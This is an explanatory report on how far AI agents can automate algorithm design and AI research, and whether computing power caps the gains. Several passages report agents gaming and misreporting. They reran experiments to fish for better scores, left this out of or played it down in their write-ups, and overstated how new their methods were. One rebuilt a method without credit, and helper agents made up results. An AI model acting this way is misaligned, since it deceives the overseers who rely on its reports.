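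This doesn't rule out a general method of algorithm design, because the average gives equal weight to every possible set of scores, and in real problems some sets are more likely than others. Suppose A and B are similar programs that always have the same score. Only four cases remain. Testing A and C finds a 1 in three of them, while testing A and B finds it in two, so a designer who knows that A and B always score the same has an advantage.

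Real problems have a great deal of structure. Bin packing, for example, can be described in one sentence, but almost all possible lists of scores have no description much shorter than the list itself. If each candidate is a string of 300 bits, a complete list has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. In real problems, similar rules also often have similar scores, and evolutionary search relies on this.

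The same reply applies to NP-hardness, which concerns the hardest inputs. Finding the best packing is NP-hard, yet FunSearch found a better rule than best fit. Undecidability is even less of an obstacle in practice, since designers usually want a better algorithm for one problem rather than the best algorithm for every problem. These theorems apply to people as well as machines, so they give no reason to expect automated design to stall where human design would not.

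### Choosing problems, guiding the work and checking it

In the October release, people chose the problems and wrote the instructions. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them. It usually worked from a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of heavy computing on average. According to thezvi, the prompt included an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Each result took very little human work, but mathematicians had already spent years working out which questions mattered and stating them precisely. The lower bound on matrix multiplication took more machine time; OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had been working on it since the October release.

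Understanding the results has been much slower. Moshkovitz spent most of several weeks studying the Unique Games proof with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Her public lecture lasted three hours and still left out one of the main steps. For the two conjectures about lists and networks, Anthropic paid Alman and Williams to turn its model's idea into a paper that people could follow before announcing it.

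Lean removes much, but not all, of the burden of checking. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, after a sign error was found. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one that matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on such a check by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge. The team found that the Lean proof for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, did not match the written paper, although Hansen thought the Lean proof was probably sound.

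People can also notice results that nobody asked for. While reading the November paper on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT realised that one of its intermediate steps would settle a question open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that the step implies that circuits that check a list of n items for repeats need at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

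## How AI agents perform at machine-learning research

A proof checker can verify whether an AI model has solved a mathematical problem, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Machine-learning research is a harder test because most of its decisions have no such check. Researchers must choose an idea and then train a model to score it. Training takes computing time, and the results vary slightly between runs and may not hold for models of other sizes. Researchers often also have to decide what to measure. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. In tests during 2026, agents did some parts of this work far better than others.

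### A contest with a clear score

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, avoids most of these difficulties. Contestants may change the training code freely, but the model must reach a fixed loss on unseen text using eight H100 chips. According to a history of the contest published in April 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, 36 contributors set 77 records over 22 months and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

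METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, which was more than half of the total progress measured in doublings. Adapted ideas gave a 3-fold speedup, and ideas invented for the contest gave 1.6-fold. Invention became more common once contestants had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The early one was Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters that the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted.

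Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR classed none of the four as a deep idea, but they looked much like a random sample of recent human records. One agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had missed for months. The agents are hard to judge from these successes because nobody published how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people guided them.

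### What a 1 per cent improvement costs

METR then ran its own agents and compared them with people by cost. In July 2026 it proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

To find the cost of human labour, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six records. Together, those records improved the time by 9.8 per cent, so each 1 per cent took about 14 hours of work. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and corrected for its tendency to underestimate. This gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

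The contributors spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. One tried about thirty ideas in three days, and only one worked, giving a gain of 3.1 per cent. Each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute", one told METR. This is direct evidence of a human bottleneck, though only for a task small enough to run on a few chips.

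METR started six AI models from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 H100 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table gives results for the best two, and shows what their horizons would be if human improvements cost less or more than METR estimated.

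| Model | Gain | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human work would buy a 4 per cent improvement, well over twice what either agent managed. But the horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which is probably too low because it leaves out the published research that contributors built on and the time they spent thinking between projects. One contributor put this thinking at about 500 hours across 18 records, which would roughly double the cost of each. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs.

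The agents' gains came early and then slowed. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. If an agent can reach only certain kinds of apple, it may pick those more cheaply than a person, but a second run of the same agent will find most of them gone. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who ran a similar automated search and found that the improvements were real but not ground-breaking, and that agents seemed "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

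The agents also overestimated their progress. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest is partly selecting for luck. If a hundred equally good variants each get one timed run, the fastest will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it really is. METR reran each promising solution at least 40 times to remove this effect.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two best agents' ideas worth accepting, but these ideas accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timing of each training step. Other changes worked only for the contest's exact target, such as stopping as soon as the loss reached it. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of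 the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

Newer models have overtaken the ones METR tested. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a version of the speedrun in which agents without internet access tried to reduce the number of training steps from 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, although no run produced a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar race to train an image classifier. Fable 5 improved on the best known solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an older one. METR's horizons are therefore too low for the best current agents, which seem to be much better at combining and refining known methods.

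### Matching a method the agents had never seen

Speedrun contestants start from code that already works well and try to make it slightly faster. Epoch AI gave agents the larger task of inventing a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which used a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), for comparison. In SDPO, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Each had to find a new method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

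Epoch AI expressed the results as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15 per cent. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and removed gains that fell outside the task, 15 per cent remained. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

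Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best outcomes. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described some reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only briefly in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also described their new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or closely followed existing work. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result, so the agents saved less human labour than their reports suggested.

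Before Epoch AI finished its analysis, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also scored below the original, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

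The 15 per cent figure compares Sol's result with SDPO, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most human ideas don't, so the figure doesn't measure how good Sol is relative to a human researcher. A fair comparison would give several people the same 3,000 GPU-hours and see how many came up with something as good. The test also covers only one method, so the agents might do better or worse on another. Fable 5 may also have been held back, because Anthropic limits its abilities in advanced AI research, according to R&D World. It still did well on the speedruns, so the limits don't block every task of this kind.

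### Research without a score

In the speedrun and Epoch AI's test, agents had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such number. They found two teams with papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent the main research question of each paper, and members of the original team then graded its answer as they would a conference submission. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

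Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions for six days each. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, Claude had $3,000 for its own running costs, additional credit for GPU experiments and full internet access, and it could hand work to other agents.

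The graders rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing nearly impossible to understand. Twelve of the study's collaborators had forecast the result beforehand, giving a median estimate of a 30 per cent chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on them, but the agents debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with almost no help.

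The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had trouble deciding which to pursue. In the personas project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, using small or artificial datasets. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

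More money would not have helped, because the two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

That reviewer was another AI model, which saw only the finished draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the missing score, which developers could use to train better research agents. Their experiment cannot show whether this reviewer is reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

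Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, those used by Kirgis and colleagues did not inflate their results. They began with ambitious claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported or made up results in five cases, and the main agent caught all five. The set-up may explain the difference, since Epoch AI's agents could raise a score by rerunning experiments, whereas Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers.

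Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach, but both papers broke the page limit, and the conference would have rejected them unread for that. The study did not compare the agents with a person answering the same questions in six days. The software that ran the agents crashed 14 times in one project and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Several leaders of the study are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced their choices.

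Kirgis and colleagues addressed the concern about software by repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex. Sol found more realistic data but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. GPT-6 and newer Claude models have since replaced both models, and the study doesn't show how the newer models would perform.

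### Whether open-ended research will stay behind

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a program can score success, and on open-ended ones. Agents have had many recent successes on verifiable tasks. In an August 2026 study covered by the Indian Express in *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, agents running Opus 4.8 improved a model's results on ten benchmarks of misaligned behaviour. Within six hours on average, their best method beat those experienced researchers had proposed. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person. On PostTrainBench, which measures how much agents can improve an existing model, a system called Locus beat the human baseline when given a great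 deal of computing power, according to Import AI (2026).

Agents that choose their own questions have done less well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers scored five papers from such agents. One gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness but 3.0 for novelty, and the other gave 3.8 and 2.2. They mostly considered the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a conference's main programme.

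These results are good evidence of a gap, but they do not show that it is growing. Researchers would have to repeat tests such as the shadow evaluations as models improve to show that, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to do. The difference between verifiable and open-ended work also does not fully explain where agents fail. Epoch AI's agents had a clear score to improve and still could not invent a good method. A score helps less when each trial takes a lot of resources and the useful ideas are very different from the ones an agent already knows.

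Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers a sudden "avalanche" of results conceivable as soon as 2027 in research on pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, he recalls that something similar happened in mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after an upgrade to a better model, groundbreaking results started to arrive one after another. He also points to a long history of researchers missing simple insights for years. Layer normalisation and the Chinchilla rule are examples.

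He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and this is the weakest part of the analogy. OpenAI's model solved about a tenth of the 4,000 or so mathematical problems it tried. Suppose an agent proposed 4,000 ideas for better pretraining and a tenth of them were good. Researchers would have to train models to find the good ones. With eight timed runs per idea, testing them all on the NanoGPT speedrun would take about 6,000 GPU-hours, twice what Epoch AI gave each agent. But METR notes that the benefit of a pretraining method for the largest models may not be clear until developers have spent millions of dollars on training. Even at $1 million per idea, testing all 4,000 would cost $4 billion. Researchers would have to drop most of the ideas after small experiments, a task agents did badly in the shadow evaluations.

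The two views conflict less than they seem to. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, predicts quick progress wherever there is a verifiable signal, and pretraining has an agreed score, the loss. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such progress would spread to research in general or become explosive. An avalanche of progress in pretraining could therefore happen while agents remained poor at choosing research questions.

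Some early signs favour Pachocki's view. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they identified in GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on the speedruns also shows how much performance can improve between model generations. Neither example shows agents finding important methods by themselves, and a forecast of an avalanche in 2027 still rests mainly on the comparison with mathematics.

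### The arithmetic of partial automation

In the toy model, the share of the work that people keep limits how far automation can speed up progress. The same holds for a single project in which agents take over the engineering and people keep the decisions, and a simple formula also allows for the agents' speed. If agents do a share f of the work s times as fast as people, a project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the speed-up is

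1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If agents do a fraction f of the work and their part becomes instant, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 80 per cent of the work therefore makes research at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share automated | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Agents instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
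| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Kapoor and Narayanan use this law to argue that a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of the work that suit AI would bring only a small overall gain if many other bottlenecks remained. That is right if agents can do half of the work, but if they can do 95 per cent of it, the overall gain is nearly seventeenfold.

The share of the work that agents could take over varies a lot, even between similar projects. One NanoGPT record took its contributor about 25 hours, 20 of them spent finding the right hypothesis. If agents had done everything else instantly, the project would have gone only 1.25 times as fast. Another record took five hours, nearly all of them spent tuning a one-line change from a published paper. If agents had taken over nine tenths of the work, the project could have gone at most ten times as fast.

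Checking the agents' work reduces the speed-up. If agents instantly do 80 per cent of a project but people need a tenth of the project's original time to check the results, the speed-up falls from 5 times to 3.3 times. Inflated write-ups like those in Epoch AI's test make this checking hard to avoid.

The work that people keep also takes up a growing share of their time. In the 80 per cent case, decisions that used to take a fifth of a researcher's time now take all of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress at OpenAI in this way.

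The formula applies to one project done in sequence. A researcher who supervises several agents can run projects in parallel, which produces more results but doesn't speed up any single chain of discoveries. Researchers could also have agents test thirty ideas instead of thinking hard about which three to try. That would shrink the human share by replacing judgement with experiments, but it would take more computing power.

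## Whether computing power becomes the limit once design is automated

A company that automates algorithm design can copy its automated designers as often as it likes, but the copies have to share the same machines for their experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 AI chips for testing ideas, or 100 chips per researcher. If a million automated designers replace the researchers and share the same 100,000 chips, each gets a tenth of a chip. The inventors of the Transformer needed only eight chips, which is tiny by today's standards, but 80 automated designers would have to pool their shares to repeat that work.

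Automated designers also need computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 per cent to train the next model and 10 per cent for experiments. It argues that running automated researchers leaves less computing power for experiments, so a company should not run them until their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. This goes too far, because a designer with ordinary ideas could still be worth the computing power it uses if it found bugs or reduced the computing power other experiments need. But each designer must still contribute more than the experiments it displaces.

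### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. The standard one for this question is

Y = [a L^p + (1 − a) E^p]^(1/p),

where Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour (human or automated) and E is experiment compute, the computing power spent on trying out ideas. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour at the start. The units make L, E and Y all equal to 1 today.

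The number p determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). An elasticity of 2 means that if researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that spends efficiently will use about 2 per cent more computing power per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, meaning plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it is below 1, meaning a shortage of either limits output.

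Complements have an elasticity below 1, so p is negative, and L^p gets smaller as L grows. At p = −1, for example, a million times as much labour makes L^p a millionth of its former size. With unlimited labour the first term vanishes, and if E stays at 1, all that remains is

Y = (1 − a)^(1/p).

This ceiling is finite. If a = 0.5, it is 2 at p = −1, 4 at p = −0.5 and 32 at p = −0.2. The table shows how quickly progress approaches each ceiling.

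| p | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

At p = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with a as the automated share of the work. Thinking and testing then happen one after the other, so making the thinking instant saves only the time spent thinking. At higher values of p, more thinking can partly replace testing.

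The ceilings also depend on the weight a, which should equal labour's share of research spending if a company spends its research money well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With a = 1/3, the three ceilings fall to 1.5, 2.25 and 7.6.

Economists have estimated the elasticity for many industries. Researchers at Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop any runaway progress in software. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts this figure to a p of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Estimates of p from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

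Some forecasts omit limits on computing power. Tadepalli, for instance, models when AI labour can replace human labour in research but leaves shortages of compute for experiments to future work.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They assumed that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power that gets the research done, so they could infer the elasticity from how the mix changes when relative prices change. Suppose computing power halves in price relative to researchers. If a company then uses four times as much computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2, and if it uses only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is 0.5.

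They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a commercial database that did not separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They priced computing power using the rental price of the chips each company probably used.

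The companies did not publish how much compute they used for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They then fitted the production function in two ways. When E was the amount of experiment compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes and removes the ceiling. When E was the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible with this production function, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

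The results differ because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, the price of a given amount of computation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Companies typically do this when they can substitute the cheaper input for labor. But the largest training runs grew faster than prices fell. If computation halves in price and the largest run becomes ten times as big, one full-size experiment costs five times as much. Measured in full-size experiments, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

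Neither estimate is reliable. If the ratio of research compute to training compute is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year, so all the variation in experiments per researcher comes from staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu concede that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that puts the ratio in doubt. It found that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the elasticity, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

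The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. This is just below 1, so the pace of progress would again have a ceiling, at about 300 times today's pace if a = 0.5. The estimate based on large experiments stayed far below 1 in every check, although the fixed ratio affects all of those checks. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

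The two estimates show that much depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, researchers can afford more of them every year as chip prices fall. But cheaper chips may not keep up if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### Getting more from the same machines

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper, thinks computing power will probably not stop automated research from accelerating until a late stage. He first questions the economic estimates, because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands or more. Economists chose the formula behind them partly because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

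Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to put p closer to 0. The economist Chad Jones suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do this within days or weeks instead of years. That may be optimistic, because a new way of doing research needs testing on the same machines. Doubt about extrapolation weakens the case for a low ceiling without providing evidence that the ceiling is high.

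Davidson also points out that the economic studies consider the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Good judgement reduces the number of experiments needed, so better researchers could matter a great deal. In the shadow evaluations, however, agents were worst at choosing which ideas to pursue. A million designers with poor judgement would mostly add to the experiments waiting for computing time.

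Better experiments could raise the ceiling, which is proportional to E in the production function. If designers learn to run each experiment with half the computing power, E effectively doubles, and so does the ceiling. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought experiment compute would probably become a limit, but they also saw ways to get much more from it. Automated designers could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and set better priorities.

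Suppose bugs currently ruin a fifth of all experiments, and stopping the rest early would halve the computing power they use on average. Eliminating the bugs and stopping early would together give 2.5 times as many useful results from the same machines. At p = −0.5, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 10. This is a strong reply to the objection, and it holds even for improvements that appear only at large scale, because large runs have bugs too.

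Removing waste from code and experiments can bring only limited gains, however. Cunningham and colleagues observe that code already using a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Once every experiment is free of bugs and stops at the right moment, further progress has to come from other sources.

Designers can save much more computing power if they can learn what they need from small models. A thousand experiments, each a thousandth the size of the largest model's training run, use only as much computing power as that one run. Better algorithms also help, since doubling the efficiency of training lets the same machines train twice as many models of a given ability.

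A designer could use small runs to screen ideas. Testing 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size takes as much computing power as one full-size run, and so does testing the best ten at a tenth of full size. With a final full-size run to test the winner, the whole search takes as much computing power as three full-size runs. Testing every idea at full size would take 1,000.

Testing ideas in small models first works only if the best ideas survive that round, and some improvements, such as multi-query attention, look poor in small models. Testing at several sizes and following the trend would identify some of these ideas, but would miss any whose trend changes above the largest size tested. Smaller experiments therefore greatly raise the limit set by computing power for improvements that behave predictably, but raise it much less for the others, which may include some of the most valuable.

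Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Progress continued anyway, which is good evidence against an elasticity of zero.

The decade's record of progress is weaker evidence about a company whose computing power stays fixed. Some of that progress came from larger training runs, and that source would end if computing power stopped growing, however many designers the company had. The number of human researchers also rose quickly during the decade, so we cannot tell from the record whether labour replaced large experiments or those experiments were never very important.

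Some improvements need no heavy computation. For example, designers can improve the software that surrounds a finished model without retraining it. Davidson argues that a shortage of computing power would stop progress only if it blocked every route to improvement. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no computation to develop, so routes that avoid large experiments do exist. It is less clear whether they can sustain progress, because designers will all pursue the easy improvements at once and may soon exhaust them.

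Davidson also imagines an unlimited number of AI researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that thought replaces computation entirely. He does not consider this feasible. The thought experiment is also a poor guide to a world with limited computing power, because AI researchers run on chips and would need far more computing power to do the arithmetic in their heads than to run the network directly.

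### How high the ceiling might be

Davidson's last argument starts from the ceiling on how much researchers could speed up software progress. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would speed it up less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He therefore puts p between −0.2 and 0.

The researchers in Forethought's interviews, who run AI experiments for a living, expected computing power to matter more than Davidson does. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, though they stressed how unsure they were. If these figures are treated as ceilings with a = 0.5, they correspond to p between −1 and about −0.23, just outside Davidson's range. The comparison is loose because overall progress also depends on how fast training runs grow.

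Davidson adds that within his range the exact value of p hardly matters until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, it seems to matter earlier. With 100 times the labour, progress is 6 times as fast at p = −0.2 and 10 times as fast at p = 0. With 1,000 times the labour, the figures are 10 and 32, a threefold difference.

He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that automation could raise effective training compute (the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Even a leading critic of the objection therefore thinks such an explosion is less likely than not. The best guess seems to be a ceiling on progress of between a few times and a few tens of times today's pace. That would leave room for a large acceleration, but the limit on computing power would remove much of the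 benefit of the millionth designer.

### Data as a second shared input

A shortage of training data could limit progress in the same way. If D, the supply of useful data, replaces E in the production function, unlimited labour gives only a finite gain when p is negative and D is fixed. This limit disappears only if automated designers can produce the data themselves.

In mathematics and programming, AI developers can largely generate training data automatically, because a program can create problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news publication Transformer, describes where this becomes difficult. Peter McIntyre's company builds training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. To teach models to resist attacks, he needs experts at attacking them, and there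 are few to hire. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, adds that much of the skill of running a research programme or a chip factory exists only in people's heads. He thinks that even if every worker at a chip maker recorded and explained their work, gathering enough data for a first training attempt would take months, and the attempt would probably fail.

Davidson answers that people learn from far less data than AI models do. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. This shows that a much more efficient learning algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show how many experiments it would take to find one.

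The limit on data is also partly a limit on computing power, because companies need computing power both to generate data and to run the experiments that identify good data. According to some guesses in the article, generating data uses around 20 per cent of AI companies' computing power. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives an example from the development of a language model called Tülu 3, in which a small set of artificial examples of following instructions unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Its developers considered the discovery lucky, but they still had to train models on the data to make it.

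### How to tell which input is scarce

Interconnects suggests watching how companies divide their computing power. If a little more computing power for research brought very rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers, so a fall in research's share would be a sign that no explosion is under way. But companies also serve customers to pay for their next machines, so research's share might fall even if they badly needed more computing power for experiments.

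According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless this computing power would otherwise have stood idle, OpenAI must have valued the extra AI labour more than the experiments it displaced. This suggests that labour was scarcer than computing power at the time, though the share may have started from almost nothing.

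The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that automation may change which input takes up most of the budget. People had spent little on computing, but in most of the agents' runs, most of the money went to experiments. METR attributed this partly to its set-up.

A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but admit it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

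The managers' answers would show which input is scarcer now, but very little about the ceiling. With a = 0.5, doubling labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast at p = −1 and 1.41 times as fast at p = 0. No manager could tell these two rates apart, yet unlimited labour would only double the rate of progress at p = −1, while at p = 0 it would increase it without limit.

Small productivity gains from AI are uninformative about p for the same reason. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. If this counts as 1.6 times the research labour, algorithmic progress would be 1.23 times as fast at p = −1 and 1.26 times at p = 0. Algorithms supply perhaps half of overall progress, so both values of p imply overall progress close to the estimate. A useful trial would need to give some teams a hundred times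 the usual AI labour with the same machines. Under the production function, their progress would be about 2 times as fast at p = −1 and 10 times at p = 0, which would be easy to tell apart.

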